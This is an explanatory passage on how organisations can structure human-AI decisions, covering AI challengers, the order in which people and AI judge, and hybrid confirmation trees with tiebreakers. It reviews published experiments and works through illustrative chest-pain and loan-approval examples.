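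None of this strongly supports making devil's advocate the AI's standard role. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, so it might suit decisions where following bad advice would be disastrous and rejecting good advice would do little harm. But with the weak AI, the analyser also reduced over-reliance, and people were more willing to work with it than with the devil's advocate.

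Stronger AI shifts the choice towards recommending. Ma, Le, Kornowicz and their colleagues used small statistical models or an early language model, and today's systems are far more accurate on many tasks. As accuracy rises, an organisation moves down the table, and it takes a larger difference in costs to justify using an analyser.

However, people check less when they rarely find anything wrong. According to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer has to pay more to keep staff checking as errors become rare, and may reasonably decide to rely on the AI alone or even to prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Over-reliance on a recommender could therefore grow as the recommender improves, and an analyser would then have more of it to prevent. But the effect would have to be very large to change the result. At 95 per cent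 accuracy, an analyser that cut over-reliance by 60 points instead of 28 would prevent 30 errors but still add 45.

Those 45 errors are the least certain part of the calculation. The figure is right only if people reject good advice as often when a current model lays out the evidence as they did in the experiment, and better evidence might lower it. None of these studies compared the roles using a current model and specialists deciding real cases, and none included a safety net.

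## Deciding who judges first

An organisation that has chosen a role for its AI still has to decide when people see the AI's output. In an advice-first order, the chest-pain patient's physician could see "keep the patient and repeat the troponin test" as soon as they open the record. In a human-first order, the physician records "discharge" or "keep" before seeing the AI's answer, and may revise that decision afterwards. The hospital could also use what researchers call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which the physician and the AI assess the case independently and a second physician decides if they disagree.

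The usual argument for having the human judge first is that a physician who has already written down an answer can't anchor on the AI's. Experiments partly support this, but they also suggest that people then stick to their own answer, even when the AI is right.

### Committing to an answer

The idea of holding back the AI's answer comes from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" is an interruption, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that makes a clinician stop and think when making a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Three versions of the software were meant to make people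 think. In one, people gave an answer before seeing the AI's; in another, they waited 30 seconds for it; and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Two ordinary versions showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary versions followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those using the forcing versions. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same meals right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people scored 57 per cent with the forcing versions and 56 per cent with the ordinary ones. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so writing down an answer may help no more than waiting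 half a minute. People also found the forcing versions more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit most from them.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates alongside the image, and others only after entering provisional findings. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a finding when the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those disagreements. Contrary to a common objection, committing first took no extra time, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate. The AI was better at the task than they were, and those who saw its estimates from the start did slightly better than those who committed first.

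*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to a good first judgement when an AI contradicts it. In the study, 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the last case contradicted the witnesses. One group rated the defendant, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their own. The other group saw the AI's rating before giving their own.

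In the last case, 66 per cent of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged the defendant correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. But after the first group saw the rating, only 43 per cent of their final answers were correct, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34 per cent. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had the same outcome. When they could see the AI's rating, about 30 per cent of people in each group correctly judged all three cases in which the AI was wrong.

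In the first experiment, only 17 per cent of people accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 45 per cent settled on "medium". The AI seems to have made people doubt a correct answer without convincing them of its own. *Judge first, then ask*, a training module on working with AI, overstates the result by citing it as evidence that people who commit first are nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI is wrong. That is true of the answers people gave before they saw the AI's, but not of their final ones. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI, which is close to what the hybrid confirmation tree does.

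### When doctors go first

Experiments with doctors have had conflicting results about which order is best. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians reasoned aloud while diagnosing cases. Those who got the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis were the most accurate, and those with no AI were the least. The physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. This is the best evidence for the human-first order, but few physicians reason aloud at work, and doing so in the study may have made participants engage more with the advice.

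*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in having doctors judge first. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. They scored 85 per cent on average when the AI answered first, 82 per cent when they did, and 75 per cent without AI. The three-point gap could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect what happens to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's advice, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

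When doctors went first in this trial, they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, a flaw that a hospital could easily repeat. The AI's answers became more like theirs, even though its instructions were to disregard what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3 per cent when the AI had. The trial therefore doesn't show how well an independent second opinion would have done. To get one, the hospital has to send the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

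People who judge first can also take an AI's disagreement personally. *The Devil's Advocate* describes a crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Each doctor saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the video in some cases and after making their own diagnosis in others. On cases of medium difficulty, the later advice prompted useful reflection. On difficult cases, it could make the doctors' performance worse. The researchers attribute this to "identity threat", meaning that doctors resist an AI that contradicts a diagnosis they have already recorded because it challenges their standing as experts. Showing the AI's diagnosis from the start provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases. If this holds elsewhere, the human-first order may work worst for senior doctors on hard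 cases, where a hospital would most want a second opinion, but a study of 30 doctors in one specialty is limited evidence for that conclusion.

Teams face a similar trade-off. In two laboratory experiments in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams made better predictions when they got an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into solving the problem together, and early advice made their decisions worse when the algorithm was poor.

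Apart from the physicians who reasoned aloud, most of these people responded less to the AI's advice, good or bad, when they judged first. Judging first therefore helps when the AI is weak but does harm when it is strong. If only one person is available to decide, the organisation should probably show the AI's answer first when the AI is clearly more accurate than that person, and otherwise ask for the person's judgement first. During a trial period, recording first judgements is worthwhile even with a strong AI, because the organisation can then see how often people adopt right and wrong advice.

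### Separate judgements with a tiebreaker

With the hybrid confirmation tree, nobody has to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using 10 datasets from earlier experiments, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

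The researchers simulated the trees afterwards, using answers that people had given without AI. For each case, they paired one person's answer with the AI's. If the two matched, that answer became the decision. If not, a second person's answer to the same case settled it. They repeated this for every possible pair of people and compared the results with the decisions people had made with the AI's advice.

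The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The original experiments presented the advice in different ways, so the results can be grouped by the order in which people judged.

| When people saw the AI's advice | Tree's lead over advice, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After answering the same case themselves | Rearrest 5.8; skin lesions 4.7; deepfakes 4.6 |
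| Alongside the case | Fake hotel reviews 6.7; news headlines 3.0; book reviews 2.2; beer reviews 0.3 |
| On a second pass through cases they had already judged | Skin cancer 3.3; colonoscopy experts 2.2; colonoscopy non-experts 1.1 |

The tree therefore did better than both the human-first and advice-first orders. Several of these leads could be due to chance, including those for skin lesions, headlines and beer reviews. The pooled figure also depends heavily on rearrest predictions made by lay people. These make up over half of the cases, and weighting the datasets by their number of cases reproduces the pooled figure almost exactly. If each dataset counts equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points.

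The gain comes from what happens when the person and the AI disagree, which they did in about a third of cases.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| People given advice ended with the right answer | 34% (adopted the AI's answer) | 80% (kept their own) |
| Tiebreakers chose the right answer | 71% (sided with the AI) | 47% (sided with the first person) |

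People given advice mostly stuck to their own view, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, were much better at backing the AI when it was right but much worse at rejecting it when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. At these rates, the tree does better whenever the AI is right in more than about 47 per cent of them.

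The first row of percentages for advice is partly estimated. Some of the original experiments did not record people's first answers, so Berger and colleagues inferred how often people switched by comparing participants with and without the AI.

### Two formulas and a worked example

Suppose a decision has two options, a person chooses correctly with probability *h*, and the AI does so with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, the tree reaches the right answer in three ways:

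- The person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

Adding these gives:

Accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

With advice, the same person settles the disagreement. Let *r* be the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing with it, and *w* the share of wrong advice they adopt. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with:

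Accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*

Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time and an AI is right 80 per cent. The table covers 1,000 cases, using the pooled rates of 34 per cent for *r* and 20 per cent for *w*.

| | Cases | Right with the tree, independent errors | Right with the tree, observed tiebreaker rates | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
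| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 150 | 112.5 | 70.5 | 120 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 200 | 150 | 142 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 862.5 | 812.5 | 788 |

The tree's accuracy is 0.863 if errors are independent and about 0.813 with the observed tiebreaker rates. Accuracy with advice is about 0.788, lower than the 0.80 the AI would score alone.

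The five-point gap between the tree's two figures is the accuracy it loses because people and AI find the same cases hard. The formula assumes that a tiebreaker is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of case. In the data, tiebreakers were right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but only 47 per cent when it was wrong. A blurred image or misleading symptom that fools the AI often fools people too. Of the 50 correct decisions lost per 1,000, 42 are cases where the AI was wrong and the first physician was right.

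The pooled figures imply that people in the datasets were right only about 69 per cent of the time, so their tiebreakers would have fallen short of 75 per cent anyway. This explains part of the gap, but not a drop to 47 per cent. An organisation that uses the simple formula with its own accuracy figures should expect the result to be too optimistic.

### Telling good advice from bad

People may use advice badly because they can't tell when it is right, or because they are too reluctant to take any. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Here the signal is right advice. Adopting it counts as a hit, and adopting wrong advice counts as a false alarm, so *r* is the hit rate and *w* the false alarm rate. Berger and colleagues calculate two quantities from them:

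Discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Discrimination is zero if people adopt right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling right advice from wrong. Response bias is positive if people tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

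The pooled rates of 34 and 20 per cent correspond to −0.41 and −0.84 standard deviations on the bell curve. That gives a discrimination of 0.43, which is poor, and a response bias of 0.63, which means people were reluctant to take advice. In the worked example, if the physician's discrimination stayed at 0.43 but the reluctance disappeared (*c* = 0), accuracy with advice would rise from 0.788 to 0.805. The best response bias for this physician and this AI is about −0.67, which would raise accuracy to 0.811.

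That nearly matches the tree without using a second physician's time. But the physician would have to defer to the AI in 81 per cent of disagreements where it was right and 68 per cent of those where it was wrong, which is close to following it every time. It's also hard to see how a hospital would train physicians to defer that often and no more. With the tree, physicians only have to judge the case in front of them.

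How reluctant people should be to take an AI's advice depends on who is more accurate. Scepticism helps when the AI is less accurate than its users. On the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent, readers given the AI's advice could have matched the tree just by accepting that advice more often. On the book reviews, people and the AI were both right well over 80 per cent of the time. There, readers would have needed to be much better at telling good advice from bad to match the tree, because it had such good tiebreakers.

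Berger and colleagues report that the model correctly identified whether the tree or advice performed better in 37 of 41 comparisons. They gave the model accuracy and adoption rates measured in the same data, so the result explains where the tree's advantage came from but provides little evidence of how well the model would predict results in a new hospital.

### What the tree costs and where it fails

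The obvious cost is a second person's time. Across the datasets, the tree needed a tiebreaker in between 20 and 49 per cent of cases. The average number of people per decision is one plus the chance of a disagreement:

People per decision = 2 − [*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)]

In the worked example, this is 1.35 judgements per case. The hospital would pay for 350 extra judgements per 1,000 cases and get about 25 more correct decisions than with advice, or one for every 14 extra judgements. The pooled results are more favourable, at one for every seven or eight. Whether this is worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be. It probably is for a missed heart attack, but not for a misfiled insurance claim.

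The extra person also makes the comparison with advice a little unfair, because in contested cases the tree draws on two people's knowledge and advice draws on only one person's. The reanalysis did not test advice followed by a second opinion. A companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. So the tree can save staff time where two people already judge every case, as in many mammography programmes.

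In the same six datasets, however, the tree was always less accurate than the AI alone. It departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. That helps if they are both right and hurts if they are both wrong, so with independent errors the tree beats the AI only if:

*h*²(1 − *a*) > (1 − *h*)²*a*

For people who are right 75 per cent of the time, this holds until the AI's accuracy reaches 90 per cent. With the observed tiebreaker rates, the limit is only about 83 per cent. Many current systems exceed that on some tasks, where the tree is less accurate than letting the AI decide. An organisation might still want the tree because it guarantees that at least one person has independently reached every final decision, which matters when the law or the public expects someone to be accountable for the decision.

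A more accurate AI widens the tree's calculated lead over advice. If the AI in the example were right 95 per cent of the time and the other rates stayed the same, the tree would score about 0.90 and advice 0.82. But people who know that an AI is rarely wrong would probably adopt more than 34 per cent of its right answers, so the real gap should be smaller.

When the AI is wrong, the tree is the worst option. Accuracy in those cases was about 12 points lower than with advice and 17 points lower than when people worked without AI. A method that improves average accuracy can therefore still do serious harm if the AI's mistakes have grave consequences, as wrongly discharging a patient would.

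The tree also fails when people judge little better than chance, because the tiebreaker is close to random. On the hotel reviews, it beat plain advice but lost to three versions that gave readers more information with the AI's answer. The largest loss, about 6 points, was to a version that showed readers how accurate the AI was. Across all 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree won 11, roughly tied two and lost these three.

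### Setting up a tree

The tiebreaker should be good at the task, since they decide every contested case. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, having someone from the strongest third break ties gained the weakest third of people 17 points compared with working with advice, but they lost about a point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could have junior doctors judge first and call a consultant only to settle disagreements.

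The consultant should see the patient's record but neither of the earlier answers. The tiebreakers in the reanalysis judged each case alone, without knowing that anyone disagreed about it. A consultant who reads "the AI says keep, Dr Jones says discharge" is weighing advice again, and may side with a colleague or against a machine. Even knowing that the case is disputed could change the consultant's judgement, and the reanalysis can't show by how much. The hospital could hide which cases are disputed by mixing some undisputed ones into the consultant's list, though this would take more of the consultant's time.

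The hospital can also choose which kind of mistake the tree makes more often. Most models produce a probability, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Berger and colleagues show that moving this threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. For chest pain, the hospital could have the AI answer "keep" whenever the risk of a heart attack exceeds 1 per cent. A physician who wanted to send such a patient home would then need a second physician to agree independently. This would lead to more disagreements, and so more tiebreaks.

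No threshold helps if the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because their agreement ends the process. The pooled figures imply that this happened in about one case in ten. If the physician and the AI both overlook how early the nurse drew the blood, the man with chest pain goes home and the consultant never sees his record.

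## What the challenger should say

A challenger could still catch the problem with the early blood test when the physician and the AI have both missed it. Asking "Have you considered other diagnoses?" probably wouldn't reveal it, since the physician can answer yes and carry on. Saying "The nurse drew the blood an hour after the pain began, and troponin can take several hours to rise" gives the physician something to act on. An organisation therefore has to decide what its challenger objects to, whether it asks questions or makes statements, whether it speaks once or joins the discussion, and whether it offers an alternative.

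### The AI's recommendation or the group's opinion

Chiang and colleagues tested two of these choices in one experiment. They asked 350 people, in 120 online groups of two or three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone from a profile of eight facts, such as the defendant's age and past crimes. The group then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and decided by majority vote. The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with few past crimes out of RiskComp's training data. Across the eight cases each group judged, RiskComp's predictions were correct for an average of 37.5 per cent of those defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

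Twenty-four groups discussed the cases without a devil's advocate. The rest had one built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the one most of the group had first made. A static version posted three criticisms of under 20 words each at the start and then posted nothing more. An interactive version replied only when a message analysed the case and agreed with the prediction that the devil's advocate opposed. Each reply challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

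| | Opposes the AI's prediction | Opposes the group's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 28 groups; no significant change in accuracy | 23 groups; no significant change in accuracy |
| Interactive | 28 groups; accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047) | 17 groups; no significant change in accuracy |

The improvement was small. A group is either right or wrong on each case, so 0.135 standard deviations is at most about 7 percentage points, or one extra correct prediction for every two groups. It may also be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269. The study compared four designs against the same control groups, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck was as high as 19 per cent.

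Most of the improvement came on defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. On Black defendants with few past crimes, where groups most needed a challenger, the devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following wrong predictions. It was given RiskComp's predictions but not told which defendants were missing from the training data. In one group, the static version happened to ask whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but it had no evidence to offer. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the challenger about the training data. It could then point out that the data included no defendants like the one being judged, which is a much better reason for doubt than a general suspicion of bias.

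Across both versions, decisions were slightly more accurate when the challenger opposed the AI than when it opposed the majority, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.064). A real effect is plausible, because criticising software doesn't embarrass anyone in the group. People also wrote less when the interactive version opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

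Groups that faced the interactive challenger to RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance at 4.1 out of 5, the lowest of any group. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without a challenger. Constant argument probably made them less sure of themselves and more irritated with one another.

### The person's own reasoning

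A challenger can also examine the argument behind a decision. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that does this without ever showing its own prediction. It works on decisions that depend on a fixed list of facts:

1. The person makes a decision, ticks the facts that support it and rates their confidence.
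2. The model calculates the probability that the decision is right given only the ticked facts, averaging over the possible values of the rest.
3. The model adds each unticked fact in turn. If the probability moves by more than four percentage points in either direction, the argument is incomplete.
4. The model removes each ticked fact in turn. If the probability rises by more than four points, that fact is unreliable, because it was counting against the decision.
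5. The model looks for the set of facts that makes the strongest case for another answer. If that answer is then more probable than a random guess, the two arguments conflict.

If an argument omits a relevant fact or relies on an unreliable one, the system asks how the person's confidence would change if they added or dropped that fact. If the facts conflict, it asks how confident the person would be in the other answer given only the facts that favour it. The system then shows its own figure and one from past cases in its training data, and the person can revise the decision. Asking first keeps people from anchoring on the system's figure.

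The invented figures for the man with chest pain show how this would work. Suppose the physician ticks only the normal blood test as the reason for ruling out a heart attack. Based on that test alone, the probability that the patient isn't having one is 95.5 per cent. Adding the pain in his left arm lowers it by 4.1 points to 91.4 per cent, so the system would just flag the argument as incomplete. If the physician had also ticked the arm pain, as a sign of muscle strain, removing it would raise the probability by 4.1 points and the system would flag the argument as unreliable.

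However, the test for conflict would miss the danger. The strongest case for a heart attack is based on the arm pain alone, which gives an 18 per cent chance. The system would raise no conflict, because a random guess between two possible answers has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Few physicians would knowingly send home a patient with an 18 per cent chance of a heart attack. In high-stakes work, the threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, rather than on the number of possible answers.

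Tian and colleagues tested the system with 402 people, using a house-price task like the one Le and colleagues used. Some had no AI, and others had a recommender, an analyser or the critical-thinking system. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the houses.

| | Recommender | Critical-thinking system |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Did not give the AI's answer when it was right | 20% | 28% |
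| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

All three differences were significant. At 80 per cent accuracy, the lower over-reliance would prevent at most 2.5 errors per 100 decisions, while the higher under-reliance would add 6.3. The two effects would cancel out only if the AI's accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. Consistent with this, people using the recommender or the analyser were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but people using the critical-thinking system were not.

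Of the 102 users who gave a usable answer, 75 would have preferred a plain recommendation, and one complained that the system "made me doubt my answers more". Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who had a degree, knew something about the housing market or were very familiar with AI. That is mildly encouraging for specialists, but none of these people were making decisions they would have to live with, and comparing many subgroups tends to produce some differences by chance.

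Tian and colleagues suggest a lighter version that shows only the most serious flaw and gives the rest on request. This might keep some of the benefit. It seems right for a busy physician, who could deal with one missing fact but would soon start dismissing full reviews of every argument without reading them.

### Questions or statements

Most of these challengers ask questions. The main evidence for this approach is an experiment Danry and colleagues published in 2023. According to Tian and colleagues, people got better at spotting logically flawed claims when an AI phrased its explanation as a question ("If [reason], does it follow that [decision]?") instead of a statement. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from clarifying questions, which an AI asks before answering to learn what the user wants. A clarifying question such as "How much risk will the bank accept?" may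 help the AI give better advice, but it does not test anyone's reasoning.

The experiment by Danry and colleagues concerned whether a conclusion follows from a reason, but many mistakes in high-stakes work are about facts. The physician's logic would be sound if the nurse had drawn the blood six hours after the pain began. If the AI knows when the nurse drew it but only asks "Did the nurse wait long enough?", it withholds a fact the physician needs and invites a quick yes. The AI should state the time and then ask whether the result still rules out a heart attack. This is a judgement, since none of the experiments with AI challengers compared putting the same objection as a question and as a statement.

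The challenger's questions also have to be answerable. The devil's advocate in the reoffending experiment kept asking about facts that were not in the defendants' profiles, such as the circumstances of a battery charge, and some groups began to make fun of it. Such questions are more useful in a hospital, where a physician can go back and ask the patient.

Statements carry the opposite risk, that the AI makes something up. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI devil's advocate that helps groups choose between job applicants. Its instructions forbid it to invent facts about a candidate or to claim that some qualities matter more than others. A hospital or bank could go further and require the challenger to cite where in the record each fact appears.

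### Speaking once or joining the discussion

The case for a challenger that joins the discussion is weaker than Chiang and colleagues' table of results suggests. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two interactive versions and the two static ones. The interactive versions seemed to make groups less likely to follow RiskComp when it was wrong, but that result was borderline (p = 0.063).

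The chat logs show why a challenger that joins the discussion can help or annoy the group. The interactive devil's advocate corrected a group that had mistaken a 21-year-old for a juvenile, and it sometimes invited quiet members to give their views, although nobody had programmed it to. It also repeated itself and often replied after the conversation had moved on. One participant told the others, "Let the devil dance by its own". Current models are faster and much less repetitive, so a new trial might get better results.

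Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, compared an AI challenger with written prompts on the same theme. They had 45 design students redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. Between two rounds of work, a third of the students reviewed their designs on their own, a third read prompts about conflicts between the site's users, and a third got objections from an AI speaking for those users. The students then rewrote or expanded an average of 0.5 ideas after reviewing alone, 1.6 after the prompts and 1.9 after the AI's objections. The difference between the prompts and the AI was not significant, so good written questions may lead people to reconsider much of what an AI challenger would.

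The AI did have the advantage of being specific. Three students who read the prompts did not add or revise any ideas, and one said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. Another student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After the AI said that older residents might not use a smartphone or computer, the student changed the chatbot to one that takes down the details and passes people to the city's call centre. No independent assessor judged whether the designs improved, and the students' own ratings of them did not differ significantly between groups.

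The students could also steer the AI by tagging its objections, which it took into account in its next round. Half of the tags were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful". The students could also put ideas off limits. Eleven of the 15 did, some of them to protect their decision to use AI or a chatbot. A hospital or bank should be wary of copying that feature, since the assumption people least want to discuss may be the one that is wrong.

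When some members of a group have power over others, a challenger that joins the discussion can also affect how the junior members feel. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

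Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. The AI followed a design from *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). After about every eight messages, it acknowledged the group's view and then gently questioned it. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's |
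|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Psychological safety | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. Seniors tended to dismiss what the AI posted, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose idea was in the message then watched the group ignore it and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. When the AI posted only its own ideas, juniors had nothing to lose if seniors dismissed them, and some were glad not to be the only one disagreeing.

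These averages come from only 12 juniors per version of the AI, all of them role-playing. Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether the AI improved any decisions. But the study is a good reason not to have a challenger present a junior doctor's doubts as its own.

A fixed timetable seems a poor way to decide when the AI should speak, because the AI has to say something every eight messages even when it has nothing to add. Lee and colleagues suggest that it ask a short question when a group is agreeing quickly or is about to vote. For most decisions, the challenger could make its strongest objection once, at that point, and speak again only if someone misreads the facts or asks it a question.

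### Whether to offer an alternative

Experiments with human groups have had mixed results on whether criticism alone works better than a rival plan, and there is even less evidence for AI. Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping The Tool Or Shaping The Mind* that researchers have mostly studied AI that criticises a person's ideas and neglected AI that proposes alternatives and then combines them. They plan to compare the two approaches on strategic decisions.

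*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a similar medical study that is still collecting data. Doctors and medical students diagnose five cases with a single recommendation each, then five more with two competing diagnoses each. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get them from two systems that each argue for one. The researchers acknowledge that any improvement on the later cases could come partly from practice, because everyone sees the single recommendations first.

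Until there are results, whether the challenger should name an alternative depends on the decision. If a bank can only approve or refuse a loan, an objection to approval already implies the alternative. If a company is choosing between ten suppliers, objecting that the recommended one may deliver late still leaves the buyer with nine others to consider. In that case, the approach in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* makes sense. Its devil's advocate names one rival candidate and gives strong reasons for choosing that person, in no more than 75 words.

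A challenger that names an alternative becomes a second recommender, though, and people can anchor on its suggestion too. The AI may also have good reasons to doubt a decision without knowing what would be better. It can then propose a check instead. For example, it can suggest repeating the troponin test without knowing whether the man is having a heart attack.

### Finding the fact that could reverse the decision

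A challenger told to be specific must still choose which facts to raise. One way is to look for boundary cases, which are real or constructed cases close to the point where the recommended decision would change. If a small and fairly likely error in one fact would turn an approval into a refusal, someone should check that fact before debating the rest.

In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that language models should challenge the explanations other AI systems give, instead of turning them into smoother prose. In one sample prompt, they ask the model to show how a slight change to an input would flip the decision. They did not test the prompts on users.

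An organisation could turn the idea into a four-step procedure:

1. List the inputs that the decision depends on.
2. Vary each input within its known error, using past records to establish how far off such figures usually are.
3. Find the smallest change in each input that reverses the decision.
4. Check the input whose change is smallest compared with its usual error.

Suppose a bank lends to a company only if its yearly cash flow is at least 1.25 times its yearly debt payments. The company would owe £1 million a year and forecasts a cash flow of £1.4 million. That is a ratio of 1.40, so the AI recommends approval. The shortfall that would bring the ratio down to the limit is:

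(1.40 − 1.25) ÷ 1.40 = 10.7 per cent

The bank also requires property worth at least £8 million as security, and a valuer has valued the company's property at £10 million. The usual errors in this table are invented figures.

| Input | Figure in the application | Limit for approval | Change that reaches the limit | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | £1.4 million | £1.25 million | 10.7% lower | 15% |
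| Debt payments | £1 million | £1.12 million | 12% higher | 1% |
| Property value | £10 million | £8 million | 20% lower | 10% |

The bank should check the cash flow forecast, because it is the only figure whose usual error could reverse the approval. The debt payments would need to change by only slightly more, but the loan has a fixed interest rate and the bank knows the payments almost exactly. This is why the procedure compares each change with the figure's usual error instead of picking the smallest percentage.

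The bank can also estimate how likely a reversal is. If such forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, there is about a 24 per cent chance that cash flow will fall short by more than 10.7 per cent. If a loan officer then checks the company's signed contracts, and they support the £1.4 million and reduce the standard deviation to 5 per cent, the chance of a shortfall that large drops to about 2 per cent. If the contracts support only £1.2 million, the ratio is 1.20 and the bank should refuse.

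The challenger's message to the loan officer can be short: "Approval depends on a forecast cash flow of £1.4 million. A shortfall of 10.7 per cent would reverse the decision, and forecasts like this are often wrong by 15 per cent. How much of the £1.4 million do signed contracts cover?" Here the AI gives the information it has and asks for information the loan officer can find out.

The bank should run the same test on refusals. A company with a forecast ratio of 1.20 would qualify if its cash flow were 4.2 per cent higher than forecast, which is also well within the usual error. A challenger that looked only for reasons to refuse would push the bank into turning down good loans.

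In the chest pain case, the input to check is when the pain began. Based on the normal blood test alone, the risk of a heart attack is 4.5 per cent if the pain began an hour before the test, but 0.2 per cent if it began six hours before. If the hospital sends patients home only when the risk is below 1 per cent, the decision depends on this time, which was recorded from the patient's memory. The physician should ask the patient again, and repeat the test unless he is sure that the pain began long before the first test.

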